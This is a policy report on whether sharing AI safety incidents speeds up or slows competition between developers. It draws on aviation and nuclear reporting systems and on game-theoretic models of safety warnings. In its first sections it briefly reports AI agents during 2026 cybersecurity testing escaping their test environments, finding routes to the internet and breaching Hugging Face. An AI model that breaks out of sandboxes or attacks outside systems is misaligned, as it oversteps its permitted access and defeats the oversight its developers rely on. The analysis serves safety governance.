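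None of the companies said that it would test its models for longer. They described changes that make testing more secure, such as better isolation, closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies. A developer could also easily fix Irregular's fault without delaying a launch. The incidents of 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence that sharing helps developers find and repair faults than that it slows a race.

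Most of the incidents that developers found in July had happened before OpenAI's announcement, so it could only help people discover them sooner. The repairs that followed presumably prevented other incidents, but nobody can count how many.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

Learning could slow a race more directly if developers waited to see how a rival's release turned out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when competing firms deploy an AI system that may be unsafe. They compare the outcome with what would maximise the firms' joint profit. By that standard, firms deploy too early if being first is valuable enough. But a firm may also delay to learn from its rival's experience for free, and then too few firms enter the market.

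An invented example shows how incident reports could affect a developer's choice between releasing a model now and waiting. Suppose two developers have models so similar that either both are safe or both have the same dangerous fault, and the chance of a fault is 20%. One developer is releasing its model now. If the other does the same, it gains 8 if the models are safe and loses 20 if they aren't, for an average of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4. If it waits and its rival's model fails, it can learn of the failure from an incident report, stay out of the market and lose nothing. If the models are safe, it gains only 5 by coming second, but waiting is still better on average, at 0.8 × 5 = 4.

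Suppose instead that the rival would hide half of its failures. A developer that waits will then release a faulty model 10% of the time, which reduces the value of waiting to 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 2. Releasing at once is worth 2.4, so the developer doesn't wait. For waiting to be the better choice, second place has to be worth more than 3 with full reporting and more than 5.5 with half of the failures hidden. Full reporting makes waiting more valuable, but a developer still won't wait if second place is worth almost nothing.

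Choi and colleagues find that firms become more likely to race to the bottom as their technologies become more alike, even though each firm can then learn more from the other's failure. One possible reason is that a firm has less to gain from waiting when its technology is the same as its rival's. If the rival failed, the firm would have to withdraw too, whereas a firm with a different technology could hope to take over the market. The summer's incidents suggest that frontier models are fairly alike in at least one respect, since models from four companies attacked real systems after the same testing fault.

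Developers also can't learn from each other's deployments if they all wait for someone else to go first, and if the first failure is catastrophic, the lesson comes too late. The incidents of 2026 do not test this mechanism, because most of them happened in training or testing rather than after a release, so other developers could learn from them without falling behind.

### Spending safety on speed

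Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show that competitors can spend cheaper safety on speed. Suppose that shared lessons reduce the risk of each release by 30%, and that developers respond by releasing 50% more often. Total risk then rises by 5%, because 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. More generally, if risk per release falls by a fraction $r$ and the number of releases grows by a fraction $g$, total risk rises when

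$$(1-r)(1+g) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad g > \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

For a 30% reduction in risk, the break-even point is about 43% more releases.

Releasing 50% more often would be a large response. A developer that releases a model every six months would have to release one every four months. If it spends two months of each cycle on testing and speeds up nothing else, it would have to stop testing, which would undo much of the safety gain. If it halves its testing instead, and this doesn't make each release riskier, it releases every five months, or 20% more often. With 30% less risk per release, total risk then falls by 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84).

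The saving is smaller still if safety mainly uses computing power. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory at full speed uses ten times as much computing power for capability research as for safety research. If shared lessons halved the computing power needed for safety research and the laboratory moved the other half to capability research, capability research would have only 5% more computing power.

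When the danger falls, the developers most likely to speed up are those that had been holding back for fear of an accident. A developer that already releases models as fast as its staff and computers allow can't go much faster, so it keeps most of the safety gain.

Some lessons from incidents slow developers down. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach uses a lot of computing power, so developers that copied it would become safer but slightly slower. A race speeds up when developers learn from an incident report how to avoid a known danger more easily, and slows when the report leads them to take more seriously a danger they had underestimated.

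A repair can also make developers bolder without changing how often they release models. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July because it thought it had dealt with the weaknesses in its internal service. If it had been less confident in the repair, it might have paused the tests for longer, and its agents would have had no opportunity to break into Hugging Face that week.

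## What incident sharing did in aviation and nuclear power

By the end of 2026, AI developers had been learning from each other's incidents for only a few months. Airlines and nuclear plants have done so for more than 40 years, long enough to examine whether accidents became rarer and whether companies competed differently. The evidence about accidents is much better than the evidence about competition.

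### How pilots report their own mistakes

In 1974, TWA flight 514 crashed outside Washington's Dulles airport and killed 92 people. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, a United Airlines flight had almost crashed for the same reason a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It decided the programme would work much better if another organisation received the reports, so in August it signed an agreement with NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System and still runs it.

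The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles reports from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The report form has a strip that identifies the sender. NASA first checks for reports of crimes or accidents, which it must pass on with names attached. For other reports, it stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes everything that could identify the people involved, along with company names (NASA, 2021). It sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others, and publishes its findings. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

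The receipt also protects the sender. The FAA can't use the report as evidence, but it can still learn of the same mistake from another source and find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent the report within 10 days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the protection excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a pilot is unqualified. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it quickly.

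The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim note that it lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations, and that companies are more willing to join because they get access to information from the investigation. This partly addresses free-riding, since a company that stays out learns less.

Removing company names encourages reporting, but it limits the reports' effect on competition. An airline can learn from them how a crew misread a runway, but not whether a particular rival is neglecting safety. The system was built to help airlines learn from incidents, and it gives them almost none of the assurance about each other's safety that could reduce racing.

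### How much safer flying became

A second body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, acts on the data. The FAA and the industry formed it in 1997. Bozin, in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, describes an industry group that Boeing, the airlines' trade association and the main pilots' union had founded in January of that year. Two national commissions had called for an 80% cut in the accident rate by 2007, and GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that in 1998 the FAA adopted a similar target for fatal accidents.

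The team looks for risks in data from many airlines and recommends changes, which airlines adopt voluntarily. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the team's members had adopted more than 100 changes by August 2018. One concerned an alarm that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that the alarm often sounded when there seemed to be no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore it. Airlines could learn from these reports that the alarm was becoming less effective without one of them crashing first. The team worked out two ways to reduce the false alarms, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

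"Voluntary" is slightly misleading here, because FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks the team identified, and can watch the airline more closely if it hasn't.

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures this risk in full planeloads, so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. By this measure, the 65 serious accidents in its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 planeloads.

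Shared reports can't take all the credit for the 83%. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and flying had been getting safer for decades. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation gives these worldwide figures:

| Period | Risk of death for a passenger | Fall from the previous period |
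|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |

Between 1998 and 2008, American risk fell to 17% of its starting level. If it had followed the worldwide trend, it would have halved. That leaves a large further improvement to be explained by the team, new rules and better aircraft together. But the comparison is rough, because it applies a worldwide trend to one country.

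The choice of years can also change the conclusion. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 380 deaths for U.S. airlines in 1996, 1 in 1998, 531 in 2001, 3 in 2008 and 52 in 2009. Comparing only 1998 and 2008 would suggest that flying had become more dangerous.

Accident counts are steadier over longer periods. Safety board figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation show 71 fatal accidents at American airlines in the 18 years to 2000 and 23 in the following 17 years. Fatal accidents fell from 12.5% of all accidents in the first period to 4.1% in the second, which implies totals of about 570 and 560. The total therefore hardly changed, and most of the gain came from a drop in fatal accidents.

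### What airlines learned from accidents

To find out whether airlines learn from each other, one has to compare airlines with different experiences. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, a period with 1,346 accidents and serious incidents. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and tested whether airlines learned more from events with varied causes. For variety they used the index

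$$-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had lower accident and incident rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. The number of past events mattered much less. Airlines reduced repeats of a particular cause when it had been the only cause of earlier accidents, but not when several causes had combined.

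An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety helps airlines learn from accidents. A pilot at the airline took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on a plane's engines. The accidents looked different, but when the airline compared them, it found that both crews had been hurrying to keep flights on time. A single accident would have been easier to blame on one careless person. A mixed collection of incidents might reveal haste in the same way among AI developers under pressure to release.

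The evidence that airlines learn from each other is weaker. Among airlines that flew several types of aircraft, accidents and incidents fell by about two per 100,000 departures each time the industry's cumulative miles, a measure of its experience, doubled. Airlines with simpler fleets showed no such decline. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that the more complex airlines have better access to industry data and departments to analyse it, or that regulators put more pressure on them. But cumulative miles rise every year while technology and regulation also advance, so the result could partly reflect better planes.

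Airlines can also fail to fix a weakness they know about. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995, which Air France had not made.

### When a near miss looks like success

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested more directly whether airlines learn from one another. It used American data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time. It found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without a clear warning of danger.

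Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it fitted a recognised category that had already caused accidents. Otherwise people tended to treat it as a success. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway in Burbank, California. Every earlier landing from this kind of approach had looked like evidence that it was safe, but this time the plane went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

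Near-miss counts can be interpreted in more than one way. In one month, monitoring equipment recorded 21 cases at Atlanta's airport in which aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, and 5 at Memphis. But Memphis had far fewer encounters between aircraft, so its rate was nearly four times as high (about 30 per 100,000 encounters, compared with 8 in Atlanta). No aircraft collided at either airport, which could reflect either skill or luck.

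Even a long record of obvious near misses may not lead to change. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airspace had been a hotspot for near misses for years, according to ThinkReliability, a firm that analyses failures.

These findings weaken the case for simply collecting more AI near misses. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, the agent's developer may conclude that the safeguard works and move on. New models can also fail in new ways, so many of their near misses won't fit a category that has already led to an accident.

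### Racing inside a mature reporting system

Airlines pool safety data while competing on fares and routes. In 2018, the FAA's shared database covered operators that accounted for 99% of American commercial airline operations, and more than 800 safety specialists belonged to a twice-yearly forum where companies discussed their problems. It's hard to tell whether sharing leads airlines to cut fewer corners. Haunschild and Sullivan cite an earlier study by Nancy Rose, which found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. In their own data, profit made no significant difference. Neither study compares airlines that shared with airlines that didn't.

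Aircraft makers compete in a way much closer to a race to deploy, because an airline that chooses one family of aircraft may keep it for decades. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling plane with engines that burned less fuel. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. Boeing had been considering a completely new design, but by the end of August it had decided instead to build the 737 MAX, a version of its old 737 with new engines.

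The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it down again. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing wanted to promise airlines that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if its pilots needed that training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to let it omit MCAS from the pilots' manual.

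On 28 October 2018, a fault made a motor move the tail of a Lion Air plane during a flight in Indonesia. The crew, which included an extra pilot, switched off the motor and landed safely, but their report to the mechanics left out much of what had happened. The next morning the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond to the fault. In an internal analysis in December, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Within days regulators had grounded the MAX worldwide. It did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

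In a September 2020 report, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a false activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. A reporting system for pilots and airlines could not have revealed this, because the plane then had no pilots outside Boeing.

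Competition isn't the only explanation. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and a stricter regulator might have caught the fault however much Boeing hurried. No one can know how Boeing would have designed the plane if Airbus had waited. But the case shows that decades of incident sharing, in a system Boeing had helped to build, did not stop the company from taking dangerous shortcuts when a rival got ahead.

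The American safety figures don't reflect this failure. The FAA published its account of the industry's "unprecedented level of safety" less than three months before the first crash. Both crashes involved foreign airlines, so the 346 deaths are not in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's figures, which cover American carriers.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry began sharing incidents systematically after one warning was not passed on. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was losing cooling water through the valve, but an instrument showed the water level rising in one part of the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event did no serious damage.

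In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at higher power could have damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell every customer not to reduce emergency cooling too early. Another department asked whether that instruction might cause a different problem, and nobody resolved the question. The federal regulator also knew about the event but did not pass the lesson on to other operators.

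On 28 March 1979, eighteen months after Davis-Besse, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Again the operators trusted the misleading water level and cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor was close to full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted. That October, a presidential commission under John Kemeny published a report that traced how the earlier warning had been lost.

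The warning did not get through because no one was responsible for making sure it arrived. A reporting body can fix that problem without changing anyone's incentives to race. Nobody seems to have kept the lesson quiet to gain an advantage over a rival, since the operators served separate regions and did not compete for customers.

People can receive a warning and still not be persuaded by it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a common response to an accident in another country is "we don't build our reactors that way". In 2026, Anthropic similarly distinguished its own incidents from OpenAI's, but it had searched its records first.

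### Ranking plants in front of their chief executives

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it works. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could lead the public and the government to shut down the whole industry. Even a careful company therefore had good reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

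INPO's staff go through reports of unusual events from every plant, pick out the important ones and tell the other operators what to do about them. Teams of inspectors, including experienced staff from other companies, then visit each plant and check whether it has followed the advice. This fixes the problem that let the Davis-Besse warning get lost.

After each visit, INPO gives the plant a grade. Once a year, it shows the companies' chief executives how the plants rank at a private meeting. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom sits among peers who know that the plant endangers their own businesses. The industry's insurer also considers the grades, so a poor one can cost money. INPO keeps its evaluations from the public, which Rees thought helped people speak openly.

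These grades show each company how careful the others are, which NASA's anonymous reports do not. They therefore come much closer to providing the mutual assurance that could lead companies in a stag hunt to choose restraint. The grades also give executives something to compete for besides output.

Peer pressure had limits, however. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner had not made sufficient changes. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote bluntly to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator, whose power to close a plant reinforced the industry's efforts to discipline itself.

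Emergency shutdowns became much less common in the 1980s, and no American plant has had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. But it's hard to separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's, because the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and all the operators joined INPO, which left no American plants outside it for comparison.

INPO's early success is even weaker evidence about racing, because INPO did not have to overcome a race to get companies to cooperate. The companies were regional monopolies, which lose almost nothing when another company does well. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even a tiny lead would then be enough for the leading company to choose complete safety.

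### Plants in a competitive market

Around 2000, about half of American reactors moved from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change at plants that were not, to account for industry-wide improvements. Safety did not get worse at the sold plants, and by her estimates it improved. They had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Another study that Hausman cites found that these plants also increased their generation by 10 percentage points.

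Her explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. Suppose a plant earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and $2 million of extra maintenance would cut the chance of a 30-day shutdown by 10 percentage points. The maintenance saves $3 million on average, so an owner who bears the whole loss will pay for it. A utility that can recover four-fifths of the loss through regulated prices saves only $600,000, so it has less reason to pay for the maintenance.

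The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it describes as problems in the data and methods of this line of research, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Competition may therefore have neither helped nor harmed safety much.

Hausman warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that owners do not bear the full cost of one because the law limits their liability. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise a company could keep earning money while it put off repairs. She adds that an owner whose plant is about to close may skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect.

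The new owners stayed in INPO, so rivals in a market can continue to share incidents. But this was ordinary competition to run existing reactors cheaply and reliably. None of the owners could win a large prize by being first, so their staying is only weak evidence that companies in a race would keep sharing.

### What carries over to AI

The best-supported lesson for AI is that somebody has to be responsible for passing on warnings and checking what other companies do with them. United knew about the danger at Dulles and Babcock & Wilcox knew about the valve, but in both cases other operators learned too late. Follow-up inspections like INPO's could be useful for AI developers even if they had no effect on the speed of development.

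Learning from incidents may still be harder for AI developers than for airlines. An airline flies the same type of plane for decades, so a fault that one crew discovers matters for thousands of later flights. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may have abilities that earlier incidents gave no reason to expect. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team needed a decade to reach its best-known result, whereas OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet the day after the company resumed testing in July 2026.

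Anonymity would also protect AI developers less. Removing the company's name can hide which of several hundred airlines filed a report. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a rival could often guess the source from the type of test or the way the model behaved, and might also learn something about the model's abilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers would probably also find it hardest to share the detailed reports they would learn most from.

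It is harder to say whether AI developers are hostages of each other. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, as nuclear operators feared. A smaller failure might only send customers to a competitor. Airbus, for example, did not suffer for Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, when regulators grounded the MAX, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863.

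This affects how much a developer gains by helping a rival. Suppose a developer could spend 1 unit of money on a detailed report that would cut a rival's chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. If the accident would lead to new restrictions that cost the developer 30 units, the report saves it 3 units on average and is worth writing. If the accident would instead bring the developer customers worth 10 units, the report loses it 1 unit on average, on top of the 1 it spent, so it does better financially by staying silent. Developers that expect severe accidents to harm everyone should therefore be more willing to share lessons about catastrophic dangers than about ordinary product failures.

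Aviation and nuclear power also had regulators that could stop a company from operating. The threat of closure made INPO's criticism harder to ignore, and a grounding order kept the MAX out of the air when a warning to pilots had not been enough. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI largely decided for itself which training to pause and for how long. If an unsafe AI developer can keep selling its products, it loses less from an accident, which weakens Hausman's reason for a competitive company to take care.

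Her warning about plants near closure may matter most for developers that are falling behind. A leading company has future profits to lose in an accident, but one that expects to run out of money unless its next model succeeds has much less to lose. It could read every incident report its rivals publish and still decide that it can't afford to delay the model.

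## How a safety warning can speed up a rival

A developer that publicly warns about a dangerous ability also reveals that it has built a model with that ability. Competitors may conclude that they are behind and speed up their own research. The warning helps people protect themselves, but if it speeds up the race, it also adds risk. Whether the warning reduces risk overall depends on how close the competitors are and on what the developer gets in return for warning.

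### What a danger reveals about its developer

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities and report the results to people outside the company. It lists nine such abilities, including breaking into computer systems, planning long sequences of steps and building new AI systems. A model that does these things well is dangerous if misused, but it is probably also good at programming and useful for research. A competitor that hears about the results therefore learns something about the developer's next product. The competitor would probably learn less from a warning that a model is good at manipulating people.

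*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what two government institutes that test AI models should pass on to similar institutes abroad. It proposes sharing testing standards and definitions of incidents freely, but keeping the results of tests on unreleased models among a few trusted partners, because leaked results could point competitors towards research they had not thought promising. Once the developer has released the model, the case for sharing its test results is stronger but still depends on how detailed they are.

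Competitors can also speed up in response to a warning that contains no technical hints, because they learn from it that the developer has got further than they expected. The developer can't easily hide this progress, since it is what made the warning necessary.

### A warning with two audiences

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this effect in isolation. A laboratory tests its model and may find proof of a dangerous ability. If it publishes the proof, defenders can protect themselves, for example by repairing software that the model could attack. A single rival also sees the warning and either keeps to its research schedule or accelerates. The warning proves that the danger is real but contains no other information about the laboratory's progress.

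A laboratory is advanced if it has reached a technical milestone but the rival could still catch up. The laboratory knows whether it is advanced. The rival doesn't, but it knows that advanced laboratories find dangers more often than others do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Ding's example |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the tests find a danger | 0.2 |
| $q$ | Chance that a laboratory with a finding is advanced | 0.7 |
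| $q_0$ | Chance that a laboratory without a finding is advanced | 0.1 |
| $v_H$, $v_L$ | Rival's gain from accelerating if the laboratory is advanced, or if it is not | 10, 0 |
| $c$ | Rival's cost of accelerating | 3 |
| $h$ | Rival's extra cost of accelerating when the danger is real | 3 |
| $b$ | Laboratory's return from warning | Varies |
| $k$ | Laboratory's cost of preparing the warning | Anything from 0 to 12, all equally likely |
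| $K_H$, $K_L$ | Laboratory's loss from pursuit if it is advanced, or if it is not | 3, 1 |
| $x$ | Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | Follows from the rest |

Without any news, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the laboratory is advanced (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1). The rival would gain 2.2 on average by accelerating but lose 3.6, so it keeps to its schedule.

A warning raises the rival's expected loss from accelerating to 6, because the rival now knows that the danger is real and that an accident would hurt it too. But the warning also suggests that the laboratory that issued it is advanced. If every laboratory with a finding published it, the chance of that would be 70%, and the rival would expect to gain 7 from accelerating. This gain is larger than the expected loss, so the rival would accelerate even though it fully believed the warning.

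In general, accelerating pays when the rival thinks that the chance of facing an advanced laboratory is above

$$u=\frac{c+h-v_L}{v_H-v_L},$$

which is 0.6 in the example. Ding shows that voluntary warnings trigger some pursuit if $q$ is greater than $u$, and none otherwise. If findings were no more common in advanced laboratories than in others, a warning would carry no news about progress and would only make the rival more cautious.

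### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

An advanced laboratory loses more from pursuit because it has a lead to protect. A laboratory warns if its cost $k$ is no higher than its return minus its expected loss from pursuit. This difference is $b-K_Hx$ for an advanced laboratory and $b-K_Lx$ for any other.

Suppose the return from warning is 4. In Ding's solution, the rival pursues after 60.6% of warnings. An advanced laboratory warns only if preparing the warning costs it less than 4 − 3 × 0.606 = 2.18, while a less advanced one warns if the cost is up to 3.39. As a result, 18% of advanced laboratories with a finding report it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. If both had the same proof of danger and a cost of 3, only the less advanced laboratory would warn.

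The rival takes this silence into account. Advanced laboratories make 70% of the findings but issue only 60% of the warnings, because they are less likely to report what they find. At 60%, the rival neither gains nor loses by accelerating, so it accelerates only some of the time. If it accelerated after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and the rival would lose by accelerating. If it never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, and it would gain by accelerating.

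### Paying for more warnings

In the example, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it. Pursuit raises the chance by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average if fewer than three-quarters of them trigger pursuit. The table compares public warnings at two levels of return and adds a confidential channel that the rival can't see.

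| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a finding | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a finding | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

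The changes in risk are small because most projects never produce a warning. With Ding's numbers, the chance of an accident is 3.6% if nobody can warn. Even if every laboratory with a finding reported it and no rival responded, the chance would fall only to 3.0%.

Most of the return in these examples is a reward from outside, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The laboratory's own benefit from a lower chance of an accident is worth only 0.75. Moderate rewards help, because without them laboratories ignore the benefit to everyone else and report too little. Risk falls most, by 0.039 points, when the total return is about 2.5. Above a return of 4.95, public warnings do more harm than good.

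A regulator that checked only the number and quality of the warnings would miss the harm and think that the reward was working well. As the return rises from 0.75 to 6.6, the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at exactly 60%, and all the warnings are accurate, but the share that trigger pursuit rises from 11% to 100%.

At a return of 4, compulsory public warnings would provoke even more pursuit than voluntary ones. Because advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, the rival would put the chance of facing one at 70% and always accelerate. With the same numbers, each warning would add a net 1 point of risk, and total risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead sent every report secretly to the defenders, and they could protect people just as well, total risk would fall by 0.6 points. The reporting laws in California and New York largely avoid this problem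 because they send reports to government offices, not straight to the public.

### How a confidential channel reduces pursuit

The confidential channel in the table reaches fewer defenders than a public warning. It lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's return from using it is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory loses 0.25 by reporting confidentially but would lose 3 if a public warning led the rival to pursue. It therefore prefers the confidential channel if more than 8.3% (0.25/3) of public warnings trigger pursuit. If the rival pursued more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to pursue. The rival therefore settles on pursuing after 8.3% of public warnings. At that rate, about a third of the advanced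 laboratories that report do so confidentially, and the rest warn publicly, as do all the less advanced laboratories.

The narrow channel mainly benefits laboratories that don't use it. Because advanced laboratories can leave public reporting, public warnings provoke much less pursuit by rivals, and both kinds of laboratory report more often. With the channel, the fall in accident risk is more than six times as large. The narrow channel alone would lower risk by 0.125 points, so public warnings remain useful.

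All this assumes that the reporting channel never leaks. But the people best able to repair software or block an attack may work for competitors, and a rival that sees many defenders suddenly busy may guess why.

### Why unrewarded warnings make the world safer in this model

If nobody rewards a laboratory for warning, its only return is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It has to pay for preparing the warning and may lose some of its lead. A laboratory that warns anyway must expect the warning to reduce the risk of an accident, even after allowing for pursuit. Ding writes this condition as

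$$L_A(\sigma-d_1x)\;\ge\;k+J_tx,$$

where $L_A$ is the laboratory's loss from an accident, $\sigma$ is the reduction in risk from better defences, $d_1$ is the extra risk from pursuit, and $J_t$ is the business the laboratory loses to a rival that pursues it. The right-hand side can't be negative. The reduction $\sigma$ must therefore be at least as large as the expected extra risk $d_1x$, and it is larger whenever preparing the warning costs anything. In the example, unrewarded warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.020 points.

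This argument holds however the laboratory's costs vary, but only if the laboratory and the public fear the same accident. Otherwise, a laboratory might warn to protect its own customers, even though the faster race that follows endangers people whose losses it ignores. Publicity also weakens the argument, because a company that hopes a warning will impress investors or influence lawmakers may issue one even when it increases risk.

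Without a reward, laboratories may also never issue warnings. When the return is as low as 0.75, the model has another possible outcome in which every laboratory stays silent, because a rival would assume that any laboratory that spoke up was advanced and would accelerate at once. Ding argues that this assumption is unreasonable because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from speaking up, and a standard test in game theory rules it out. Real companies could still stay silent if none of them wants to find out how competitors would react.

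Two more assumptions matter for AI. The model leaves out test scores and other direct evidence of ability, which real warnings often include. It also assumes that the rival can catch up. If the leader were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to advertise their findings. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not from data, so we can't use them to estimate how often a real warning would lead to pursuit.

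### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private, except in highly decisive races. Publishing can help because a competitor that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks to win. In one set of results, with strong enmity, keeping capabilities private becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6, where a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time.

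The switch happens because rivals that can see they are nearly level quickly become more careful when luck matters more, since cutting safety a little then improves their chances of winning less. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from states that know they are weak and gamble on winning anyway. These states become more careful more slowly as luck matters more.

The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases:

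| | Small gap behind the leader | Large gap behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed this race, because the United States was responding to a lead that didn't exist.

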